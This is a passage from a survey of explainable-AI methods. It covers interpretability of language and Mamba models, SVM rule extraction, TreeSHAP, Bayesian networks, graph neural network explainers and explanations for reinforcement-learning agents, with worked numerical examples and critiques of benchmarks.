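The older catalogues include some forerunners of this work. Gilpin and colleagues have a class for methods that explain a network's representations, and Guidotti and colleagues list methods that find inputs to which a neuron responds strongly. But most of the catalogued methods explain an output by its inputs. A circuit inside the network doesn't fit that format well, and is of little use to a refused loan applicant. The older catalogues also predate much of the work on language models, which came after 2021.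 Even Palikhe and colleagues label only two of their 24 methods as mechanistic.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that a language model's circuits involve relatively few of its neurons. If so, researchers could study a circuit neuron by neuron despite superposition, without first training a sparse autoencoder.

That would still not make a whole network understandable. Someone who knew what every neuron in a circuit responds to would still have to work out how the neurons produce an answer together. *From Approximation to Emergence* also lists more general limits: circuits can be incomplete, interventions can push a network into states it would not normally reach, and the labels people give to features can be biased.

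### Explaining Mamba

Ali and colleagues use hidden attention to apply explainers designed for transformers to Mamba. This produces about a thousand times as many attention matrices as a transformer, so they average the matrices within each layer before combining the layers. The doubts about attention as an explanation also apply here, and the basic weights cover only the recurrence, not the other operations in each Mamba layer.

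*MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) instead adapts layer-wise relevance propagation. It identifies three places where the total relevance changes as it passes back through the network. One is a gate that multiplies two numbers. If the numbers are 2 and 3, the usual gradient rule gives each a relevance of 6, so the total is twice the output, as it would be with occlusion. MambaLRP halves both scores. In the other two places, it treats the changing values of A, B and C as constants and does something similar for the activation function.

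On ImageNet photographs, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues altered the most and least relevant parts of each image and measured the gap between the two effects. MambaLRP scored 4.72, compared with 2.68 for the best method based on hidden attention and 1.22 for Integrated Gradients. MambaLRP treats A, B and C as constants, and without this step its score fell to 0.14. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) explains that fixing these values makes the recurrence linear, so relevance is easy to pass through it. But fixing them also ignores how an input changes what the model remembers, as in the example with the cleared memory.

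Another test reversed the ranking. In *LaTIM*, Pitorro and Treviso (2025) trained Mamba to copy a sequence, so they knew which input each copied token should depend on. They scored how well each method found these inputs, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect result. Their own method, which splits each layer's output into contributions from individual tokens, scored 0.88, while hidden attention scored 0.84 and MambaLRP 0.40. Each team's method scored highest on that team's own test, and the tests measure different things, as do the perturbation tests and known-answer tests for time series. LaTIM is approximate for standard Mamba models because one of their functions does not split exactly into a sum. Removing that function makes LaTIM exact but requires training a different model.

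*MambaLIFT* (2026), a method from November for an image version of Mamba, addresses the problem of fixed values more directly. It compares the input with a reference and divides the credit for each product among all its factors, including those that control the memory. It also tracks the contributions of the carried-over state and the new input separately until their paths merge.

Researchers have also studied these models mechanistically. Several recent recurrent language models store their memory in a matrix, to which each token adds a small update. *WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) trains a sparse autoencoder whose learned patterns have the same form as these updates, so a pattern can replace an update directly. Replacing an update kept the model's predictions closer to the original than deleting it did in 92.4% of cases for a small Qwen model and 88.1% for Mamba-2.

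Beating deletion is a fairly weak test, because a replacement can do better than deletion and still distort the prediction. The patterns are also unstable. Fewer than 1% of them recurred when Young retrained the autoencoder from different random starting points. On a larger Qwen model, the replacement test did no better than chance.

Researchers also cannot assume that findings about transformers apply to state-space models. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that circuits in the two architectures have a similarity of 0.78 for their activations but only 0.23 for their functions. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) notes that most mechanistic research still concerns transformers, and treats how a fixed-size memory affects a model's concepts as an open question.

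### From text to signals

The main experiments on MambaLRP and LaTIM use text or images. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) report a rare, cautionary test on signals in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mamba's Selective Gate in Financial Markets*. They trained Mamba on about 21 years of daily stock data and used a sparse autoencoder to look for features that represent rising, falling and sideways markets. At first, the features identified these market regimes perfectly (F1 = 1.00).

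Two flaws in the experiment together produced this result. The experiment used some of the model's inputs to define the regimes, and it also trained the model to predict those regimes. With only one flaw present, the score was at most about 0.40. With both removed and further controls added, it was 0.398. Logistic regression on the raw inputs scored 0.435, and features from an untrained Mamba scored 0.364. Only a small group of features survived, and these correlated with measures of financial stress that the model had never received.

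The comparison with an untrained network is easy to adopt and would be useful well beyond finance. A supposed market regime is usually harder to check than whether a feature for French responds to French text, and here the perfect score had looked like proof. Roy and colleagues also write that they know of no previous mechanistic work on state-space models in any field, but Young's paper and the comparison of circuits had both appeared months earlier.

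Time series foundation models are newer models, trained on large collections of series from many fields, that users can apply to a new series without retraining. Xie, Odonnat and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models*, observe that most recent designs are transformers, so attention-based and mechanistic tools should in principle apply to them. More general explainers can also work, as Kechris and colleagues showed when they traced TimesFM's errors mainly to an underestimated trend.

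Xie and colleagues' own subject is how to adapt these models, and some of the adaptations affect what an explanation has to cover. One option is to retrieve similar past series and give them to the model along with the new one. An attribution limited to the new series would then miss part of the input. Another is to combine the forecasts of several models:

forecast = Σ αₖ × fₖ(x)

The weights αₖ resemble attention, but each term αₖ × fₖ(x) is exactly what model k adds to the forecast. A user can therefore see which model contributed most, but not why that model made its forecast or why it received its weight. Fine-tuning changes the model, so an explanation of the original may no longer hold.

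Work on explaining sequence models has progressed much further for text than for signals. Researchers now have methods for every major architecture used on text, and they can often test these methods by deleting a sentence or planting a hint. They still lack a reliable way to tell whether a model's account of its own reasoning is complete. For signals, recurrent and convolutional models have many explainers and a growing number of tests. The tools for Mamba and the foundation models mostly exist, but there is little evidence that they work on signals. MambaLRP and LaTIM do not require words as input, so researchers could try both on synthetic series with known answers before anyone relies on them for heart recordings.

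## Support vector machines, tree ensembles, graph networks and learning agents

General surveys of explainable AI cover the older and less common model families unevenly. *Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods through Their Output Formats* (Vilone and Longo, 2021) has separate headings for ensembles, support vector machines and Bayesian networks, but none for graph neural networks or reinforcement-learning agents. Those two are also the hardest to explain with existing tools. Explainers made for tables work on forests and support vector machines, which usually take tabular data, but they don't account for the links in a graph or the way an agent's actions depend on one another.

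### Support vector machines

A support vector machine (SVM) classifies a new example x by comparing it with stored training examples:

f(x) = sign(Σ αᵢ × yᵢ × K(xᵢ, x) + b)

The kernel K compares two examples, yᵢ is 1 or −1 depending on the class of stored example i, αᵢ is that example's learned weight, and b is a constant. Only a few training examples, called support vectors, have a weight above zero. They lie closest to the boundary between the classes, so they are the hardest to classify and poor illustrations of a typical member of their class.

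Suppose an SVM has four support vectors, (1, 1) and (−1, −1) in one class and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) in the other, each with a weight of ⅛. With b = 0 and the kernel K(x, z) = (x₁z₁ + x₂z₂)², the decision function simplifies to x₁x₂. The predicted class depends only on whether the two features have the same sign, which is hard to see from the list of support vectors and weights.

According to *Comprehensible credit scoring models using rule extraction from support vector machines*, the opacity of support vector machines (SVMs) keeps them out of applications such as medical diagnosis and credit scoring. Researchers mostly responded by extracting if-then rules from SVMs. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues group these methods by whether they use only the support vectors, add the boundary between the classes, or also add the training data.

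Núñez, Angulo and Català (2002), in *Rule extraction from support vector machines*, combine support vectors with training data:

1. Cluster the training examples of each class and take the centre of each cluster as a prototype.
2. Draw an ellipsoid around each prototype, using the farthest support vector in the cluster to fix its first axis.
3. Split any region that overlaps another class, for example because it contains one of that class's support vectors. Repeat this up to a set limit.
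4. Turn each region into a rule. An ellipsoid gives an equation, while a box gives a range for each feature.

They tested the method on Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements, with 30 random splits into training and test data. The SVM had an average error of 0.03, compared with 0.047 for the box rules. One rule covers versicolor flowers with petals 2.89 to 5.17 cm long and 0.90 to 1.79 cm wide. Another covers virginica flowers with petals 4.66 to 6.51 cm long and at least 1.27 cm wide. Both rules also set limits on sepal size, but a flower with petals 5 cm long and 1.5 cm wide can satisfy both, so the rules do not always give a single label.

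Núñez and colleagues report accuracy but not fidelity, which is how often the rules agree with the SVM. The two error rates show only that they agree on at least 92% of the flowers. Any disagreements are probably near the decision boundary, where a user is most likely to want an explanation.

*A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) notes that a later method by Fung handles only linear SVMs and that another, SQRex-SVM, handles only two classes. The Active Learning-Based Approach (ALBA), by Martens, Baesens and Van Gestel (2009), is more flexible. It replaces the training labels with the SVM's predictions, creates extra examples near the support vectors, and uses the SVM to label those too. It then learns rules from this data, which is densest near the decision boundary. *Eclectic Rule-Extraction from Support Vector Machines*, by Barakat and Diederich, distinguishes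 methods that analyse the support vectors from methods that learn from the SVM's predictions. ALBA does both, but it uses the support vectors only to decide where to create the extra examples.

Another method explains a decision by the support vectors that contributed most to it. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Vilone and Longo, 2020) describes this as finding the most similar examples of the same class. The contributions are exact, since the output is their sum, but the similarity can be misleading. For the input (2, 3) in the example above, (1, 1) and (−1, −1) each contribute 25/8, although (−1, −1) lies in the opposite corner. The other two support vectors contribute −1/8 each, for a total of 6.

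Barredo Arrieta and colleagues found no method for explaining SVMs dated after 2017. They suggest that deep learning displaced SVMs, or that people already understood SVMs well enough. The first explanation is more convincing. Martens and colleagues still called SVMs state of the art for classification in 2009, and the overlapping Iris rules do not suggest that explaining them was a solved problem. LIME and SHAP, which appeared in 2016 and 2017, probably also reduced the need for special methods. Some work continued, such as *Rule Extraction in Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Model Explainability* (2019), which extracts rules from one-class SVMs. These models learn what normal data look like and flag everything else.

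### Tree ensembles

*Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* lists two kinds of explanation for tree ensembles, simplification and feature relevance. The usual simplification is a single tree trained on random records that the ensemble has labelled. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues found few other simplification methods made for ensembles. They infer that either the existing methods are good enough or model-agnostic explainers already meet the need. The second reason is more likely, because a tree that is faithful to the ensemble is hard to keep small.

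Breiman's original method for measuring feature relevance in random forests shuffles one feature's values among records that a tree did not train on and measures how much accuracy falls. This ranks features for the model as a whole but cannot explain an individual decision, such as why a particular loan was refused.

TreeSHAP, which Lundberg, Erion and Lee introduced in 2018, computes Shapley values for a single decision without sampling. Suppose a tree first tests feature x₁. Half of the training records fail and get the output 0. The others go on to a test of x₂, which a third of them pass, for an output of 6, while the rest get 0. The record to explain passes both tests. If a feature is unknown, TreeSHAP follows both branches of its test and weights each by the share of training records that took it:

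| Known features | Expected output |
|---|---|
| None | ½ × ⅓ × 6 = 1 |
| x₁ only | ⅓ × 6 = 2 |
| x₂ only | ½ × 6 = 3 |
| Both | 6 |

Feature x₁ adds 1 to the output if it is included first and 3 if it is included second, so its score is the average, 2. Feature x₂ adds 2 if it is included first and 4 if it is included second, so its score is 3. The starting value of 1 plus the two scores equals the output of 6.

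TreeSHAP is fast because each leaf depends only on the features tested on the way to it. A model with 100 features has about 10³⁰ sets of features, but a path with six tests involves at most six features, which form at most 64 sets. TreeSHAP also groups these sets by size as it moves down the tree, so the work per leaf grows with the square of the depth instead of doubling at each level. The Shapley values for a sum of trees are the sums of each tree's Shapley values, so TreeSHAP can treat each tree separately and add the results.

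TreeSHAP's values are exact only in the sense that they have no sampling error. The method still needs a rule for how an unknown feature affects the output, and its branch weights only approximate that effect. Suppose no record that fails the test on x₁ has a value of x₂ that would pass. Knowing x₂ would then guarantee an output of 6, not 3, and the Shapley values that respect this correlation would be 0.5 for x₁ and 4.5 for x₂. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* lists feature independence as an assumption of Kernel SHAP but not of TreeSHAP, which overstates how well TreeSHAP handles correlated features.

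Barredo Arrieta and colleagues also found little work on boosting, where each new tree corrects the earlier ones, or on stacking, where one model combines the outputs of several others. TreeSHAP works on both boosted trees and forests, because both add up the outputs of their trees, but it cannot explain a stack that includes a neural network.

### Bayesian networks

*Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* classes Bayesian networks as transparent, as do Barredo Arrieta and colleagues. But Vilone and Longo's 2021 survey has headings for explaining these networks with rules, text, pictures and combinations of the three.

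A small network shows why someone might want an explanation. Suppose diseases A and B are independent, each affects 10% of patients, and either one always causes a fever, which has no other cause. The network has two arrows, from A to fever and from B to fever.

| What the doctor knows | Probability of A |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% |
| The patient has a fever | 53% |
| The patient has B | 10% |
| The patient has a fever and B | 10% |

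Confirming B brings the probability of A back down to 10%, because B already accounts for the fever. No arrow joins A and B, so a doctor who understands every arrow and number could still find this surprising.

The doctor might want an explanation of the evidence, which is the combination of causes that best accounts for it. For a fever alone, "only A" and "only B" each have a probability of 47%, and "both" has 5%. Or the doctor might want an explanation of the conclusion, which shows how the findings led to the probability of A. Removing one finding at a time does not show this well. If the doctor knows about both the fever and B, removing the fever leaves the probability of A at 10%, so the fever looks irrelevant, even though B affects the probability of A only when the fever is known.

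Barredo Arrieta and colleagues accept that a Bayesian network with overly complex variables stops being easy to follow. But the label "transparent" overstates how easy even small networks are to understand, because it describes only access to the model's parts. A user may still need help with the reasoning that combines those parts, even in the fever network, which has three simple variables.

Bayesian networks can also serve as explanations. *BAGEL* (2022) describes PGM-Explainer, which alters the input of a graph neural network, records the predictions and fits a Bayesian network to the results. If the Bayesian network is large, its user will have to interpret a second model.

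### Graph neural networks

A graph neural network keeps a list of numbers for each node. In each of its several layers, every node combines messages from its neighbours and uses them to adjust its own numbers. After two layers, a node's prediction can depend only on nodes up to two links away.

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, give several reasons why methods for explaining image models work poorly on graph networks. A link either exists or does not, so an explainer cannot weaken it gradually, as it can dim a pixel, without creating a graph that could never occur. In some graphs, the nodes have no labels and only the structure carries meaning, so scoring single nodes may be pointless. Molecules and citation networks are also harder for people to read than photographs.

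Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, look for a small part of the graph that is enough to produce the prediction. Let S be a candidate subgraph together with its node features. They choose the S that has the most mutual information with the prediction Y:

I(Y; S) = H(Y) − H(Y | S)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(Y) is fixed once the network is trained, so the task is to minimise the uncertainty that remains when the network is given only the subgraph. A size limit keeps the explanation from including the whole graph.

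Taken literally, this formula rewards confidence in any label. Suppose the network predicts that a person will take up basketball. A subgraph that gives basketball a probability of 90% leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. One that makes the network 99% sure of sailing leaves only 0.08 bits, so it would win. For users who want to know why the network predicted a particular label, Ying and colleagues minimise a different quantity:

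−log P(y | A ⊙ σ(M), X)

Here y is the predicted label, A is the table of links and X holds the node features. M holds one adjustable number per link, σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two tables entry by entry. A graph with thirty links has more than a billion subgraphs, too many to check, but gradient descent can adjust all the entries of M together. Penalties favour a small mask with values near 0 or 1, and a threshold then removes the weak links. A second mask selects the node features.

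On artificial graphs with planted patterns, GNNExplainer was up to 43.0% more accurate than the alternatives at finding the explanation. On real molecules, it picked out known chemical groups such as NO₂. Ying and colleagues call it model-agnostic because it works on any graph neural network, but it needs the network's gradients, so by the usual definition it is specific to that model family.

Yuan and colleagues divide explainers into instance-level and model-level methods, which correspond to local and global ones. They sort instance-level methods by how they obtain their scores:

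- Gradient and feature methods use the network's gradients or its hidden values.
- Perturbation methods, such as GNNExplainer, mask parts of the graph and observe the prediction.
- Decomposition methods pass the output back through the layers, like layer-wise relevance propagation.
- Surrogate methods fit a simpler model to nearby examples.

The only model-level method Yuan and colleagues knew of was XGNN, which trains a generator to build graphs that the network strongly assigns to a class. They warn that such graphs may not exist in the real world. Later alternatives include *GNNInterpreter* (2022), which learns a distribution of graphs typical of a class, *PAGE* (2022), which uses prototypes, and *GnnXemplar* (2025), which describes a network's behaviour in natural-language rules. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022) adds a third category to the scheme,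 for networks that explain themselves.

The newest large comparison favours simpler methods. Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, tested eight explainers on ten tasks and generated about two million explanations. Their main measure, pertinence, compares two ways of altering the graph step by step, one in the explainer's order of importance and one in random order. It is the share of steps at which the explainer's order lowers the output more, so random scores should get about 0.5. These are the averages for classifying nodes:

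| Explainer | Pertinence of features | Pertinence of links | Links removed before the prediction changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.94 | 0.87 | 37.0 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.94 | 0.86 | 38.4 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.90 | 0.54 | 42.8 |
| GraphMask | 0.52 | 0.43 | 61.4 |

Input × Gradient multiplies each input by its gradient. It took about 0.01 seconds per explanation, compared with 0.87 for GNNExplainer, and always gave the same answer for the same input. This contrasts with the 2019 view of Ying and colleagues, who dismissed gradient methods as unsuitable for graphs.

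Nerini and colleagues suggest that GNNExplainer does worse because it has no access to the network's internals and relies on random changes. This seems wrong, because GNNExplainer learns its mask by gradient descent through the network. A likelier reason is that GNNExplainer selects links that are enough to preserve the prediction, while the test removes links to see whether the prediction fails. If either of two links is enough, a good explanation containing only one of them can do badly on this test, because the other link still preserves the prediction. GraphMask's score of 0.43 does not prove that it is worse than chance, because the measure counts ties as failures.

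The benchmark also leaves out several well-known graph explainers, including PGExplainer, SubgraphX and GNN-LRP, because they did not handle every task, did not score both features and links, or lacked an open-source licence. It therefore cannot show that Input × Gradient beats graph-specific methods in general. All the networks had only two layers. The company that owns the benchmark's software does not allow its release, so other researchers cannot easily extend the comparison.

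Another weakness of earlier tests is that they often covered only one trained network. *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2025) reports that networks with different random starting weights can vary substantially in robustness. It therefore trains ten networks and averages the results, which takes more computation but makes a lucky result less likely.

### Reinforcement-learning agents

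A reinforcement-learning agent observes a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r and arrives in a new state s′. Its policy determines which action it takes in each state. Many agents learn a value Q(s, a), the total reward they can expect if they take action a now and act well afterwards. Q-learning updates this estimate after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

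The learning rate α controls the size of the update, the maximum is over the next actions a′, and γ makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a delivery robot with a low battery can drive straight on, collect a reward of 2 and then run out of power. It can instead turn towards a charger, receive a reward of −1 and collect 10 for a delivery on the next step. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the detour is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, so the robot turns.

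An attribution for this single action would probably highlight the battery gauge. It would not show the later delivery that makes the detour worthwhile, because the delivery is not part of the input. A badly trained robot that always turns left might take the same action here. To tell the two apart, a user has to see what each does next or how it behaves in other states.

Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, found no agreement among specialist surveys on how to sort such explanations. Puiutta and Veith keep the local, global, intrinsic and post-hoc labels used for classifiers. Dazeley and colleagues separate explanations of what an agent perceives from explanations of the action it chooses. Milani and colleagues use three classes that fit agents better:

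- Feature importance identifies the parts of a state that affected an action, such as the robot's battery gauge.
- Explanations of the learning process and the task show which past experiences or rewards led to the behaviour, such as earlier trips on which the battery ran out.
- Policy-level explanations describe long-term behaviour, for example with the rule "recharge whenever the battery is below 20%".

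Saulières instead classifies methods by what they explain (a policy, a sequence or a single action) and how they explain it. Most work on policies tries to make the whole policy readable. The survey lists 54 works that learn an interpretable policy directly, often as rules, a tree or a hierarchy of subtasks, and 34 that imitate an opaque policy with a surrogate. Half of these surrogates are decision trees. Other methods summarise a policy through examples. HIGHLIGHTS, by Amir and Amir, shows what the agent does in the states with the largest gap in value between the best and worst actions. The robot's choice at the junction has a gap of 8 − 2 = 6, so it might appear in such a summary.

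Saulières counts 176 works on policies and 90 on single actions, but only 13 on sequences of actions. He suspects the gap comes from research on classifiers, which explains either one decision or the whole model. For the delivery robot, the most useful explanation is a sequence (turn, recharge, deliver), which does not fit naturally into either the local or the global category.

Counterfactuals are also scarce for agents, and the robot's owner might learn from an ordinary one only that the robot would have gone straight with a full battery. Gajcin and Dusparic's method restricts the alternatives to states the agent could reach by its own actions. Saliency maps are common, but Saulières notes that they suit only agents that take images as input.

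The survey appeared in a journal in October 2026 but covers papers only up to 2024. Of the 238 papers directly about explaining agents, 55 (about 23%) compared their explanations with those of another such method, and 55 included a user study. Some researchers have started to address the shortage of comparisons and user studies. Xiong and colleagues built a benchmark for feature importance, and Pierson and colleagues ran a user study that compared HIGHLIGHTS with saliency maps and with graphs of an agent's behaviour. But there is no common measure for comparing an explanation of one action with a summary of a policy, and such a measure would probably have to be based on a specific task for the user.

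### Model-agnostic explainers or separate methods

Theissler and colleagues asked for more model-agnostic explainers, while a paper reviewed by Saeed and Omlin called for new methods designed for graphs. Model-agnostic explainers have a strong case for tabular data, because a method like LIME can explain an SVM, a boosted ensemble or a stacked model without any change, and will also work on whatever replaces them. Much of the work on extracting rules from SVMs lost its value when people moved to other models.

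To explain a model by removing parts of its input, someone has to decide which parts to remove, what to replace them with and which output to explain. These choices are harder for graphs and agents than for tables. Removing one link from a graph may cut off many nodes, and an agent's output could be an action, a sequence or a total reward. If a method doesn't specify these choices, its users have to make them, which is the hardest part of the explanation.

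Family-specific methods are worth the effort when the model's structure makes an otherwise impractical calculation easy, as it does for TreeSHAP. GraphMask's scores suggest that designing a method for one family does not guarantee better explanations. Gradient methods fall between family-specific and model-agnostic methods because they work on most neural networks but not on trees.

Time-series classification is a good test of the argument because very different models compete there:

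| Classifier | How it decides | Explanation its structure offers |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour with dynamic time warping | Copies the label of the most similar series | The neighbour itself |
| ROCKET | Applies thousands of random filters, then a linear model | A score for each filter |
| HIVE-COTE | Combines several kinds of classifier | The vote of each component |
| Convolutional network | Applies learned filters in layers | Class activation maps and gradients |

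ROCKET is hard to explain even though its final step is a simple linear model. It computes features with random filters (also called kernels, but unrelated to SVM kernels). One feature is the share of positions where a filter's output is positive. The filter (−1, 1), for example, measures the rise from each point to the next. On the series (0, 1, 3, 2), the rises are 1, 2 and −1, so the share is ⅔. Changing the 3 to 3.1 leaves the share at ⅔, so its gradient is zero and Integrated Gradients would give this feature no credit. The linear model's weights give the feature an exact score, but few users could interpret thousands of scores for random filters.

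Checking whether all four classifiers rely on the same part of a heartbeat therefore requires a model-agnostic explainer that uses the same segments and replacement values for each. This supports Theissler and colleagues' request. The comparison is still imperfect, because a flat replacement segment might barely affect one classifier but greatly change the distances that another uses. It can also be slow. If an ensemble needs one second per series, an explainer that uses 1,000 altered copies takes almost 17 minutes per heartbeat.

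The two remedies are also useful together. Kernel SHAP's poor result on engine-noise recordings may have come from drawing too few samples. Before using Kernel SHAP on ROCKET or HIVE-COTE, a researcher could train a tree ensemble on the same segments and compare its Kernel SHAP and TreeSHAP scores, provided both methods treat missing segments in the same way. A large difference would show that Kernel SHAP needs more samples. Researchers couldn't detect this from Kernel SHAP's scores on a model that has no exact method for comparison.
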